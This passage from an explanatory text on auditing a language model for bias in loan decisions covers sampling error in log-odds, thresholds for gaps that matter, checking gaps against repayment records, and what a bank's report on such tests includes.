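average ± 2.26 × s / √10

In the example, s is 0.3 for the age pair and 0.2 for the town pair. The interval covers differences in phrasing for this one pair of files. A general claim about age would need many pairs, as in Tamkin and colleagues' study.

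If the provider hides token probabilities, the bank has to sample answers and count them. The standard error of log-odds estimated from n samples is roughly

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Suppose the two applicants' probabilities of approval are 0.979 and 0.950, which are 0.90 apart in log-odds. With 1,000 samples each, the standard errors are 0.22 and 0.15, so sampling alone gives the gap a margin of error of about ±0.5. With 100 samples each, the bank would expect only two refusals for one applicant and five for the other, too few to tell the two probabilities apart.

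A gap that survives all these changes is a stable response to the content of the files, but it may still be a mistake. The bank should check its records to see whether older borrowers with similar incomes and debts repaid less often. If they repaid equally often, the gap is a mistake, but if they repaid less often, it may reflect real information, though the law may forbid the bank to use it. When there is no outcome to check, as with the tone of a comment, the model's probabilities have to be compared with human judgments.

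These checks are needed even for a well-calibrated model, because a model can be well calibrated over a whole set of cases and still change its answer for an irrelevant reason in some of them. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the better-calibrated models were not less biased.

### When a real gap is too small to matter

An interval that excludes zero suggests that a gap is real, but the gap may still be too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues therefore decided in advance to call a model biased only if the whole interval for its effect lay above 5 changed verdicts in 100. The bank might choose a stricter limit of one changed decision in 100.

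Whether the age pair's log-odds gap of 0.90 exceeds that limit depends on how close the cases are to the threshold and whether the bank samples its answers. With sampling, probabilities of 0.979 and 0.950 (an average log-odds of 3.4) mean 29 extra refusals per 1,000 for the older applicant, which is over the limit. At an average log-odds of 7, the same gap would cause about one extra refusal per 1,000.

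The same reasoning applies to gaps that seem to have vanished. The town pair's interval includes gaps of up to 0.14 in either direction. For borderline applicants, a gap of 0.14 could mean a difference of 3.5 percentage points, which the bank couldn't call negligible. At an average log-odds of 3.4, the same gap is less than half a percentage point. Huang likewise warns that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

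A small gap can also matter, even if it never changes a label, when the bank uses the probability to rank applicants or set interest rates. Shifts that leave the label unchanged are common. For four of the irrelevant changes that Lukassen and colleagues tested, such as swapping the responses or claiming that most people preferred one of them, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts.

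Someone reporting the result should therefore give more than the two labels. For the invented age pair, the bank could write that the model approved both applications, with probabilities of 0.979 and 0.950, and that the gap in log-odds was 0.90, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.11 over ten paraphrases in twelve versions each. The bank should also report the gap for the control pair, how many of the 240 prompts had a changed label, and whether the probabilities were read from tokens, estimated from samples or stated by the model. It should include the model version, the date and the full text before the answer, because token confidence depends on the context in which the tokens are scored.
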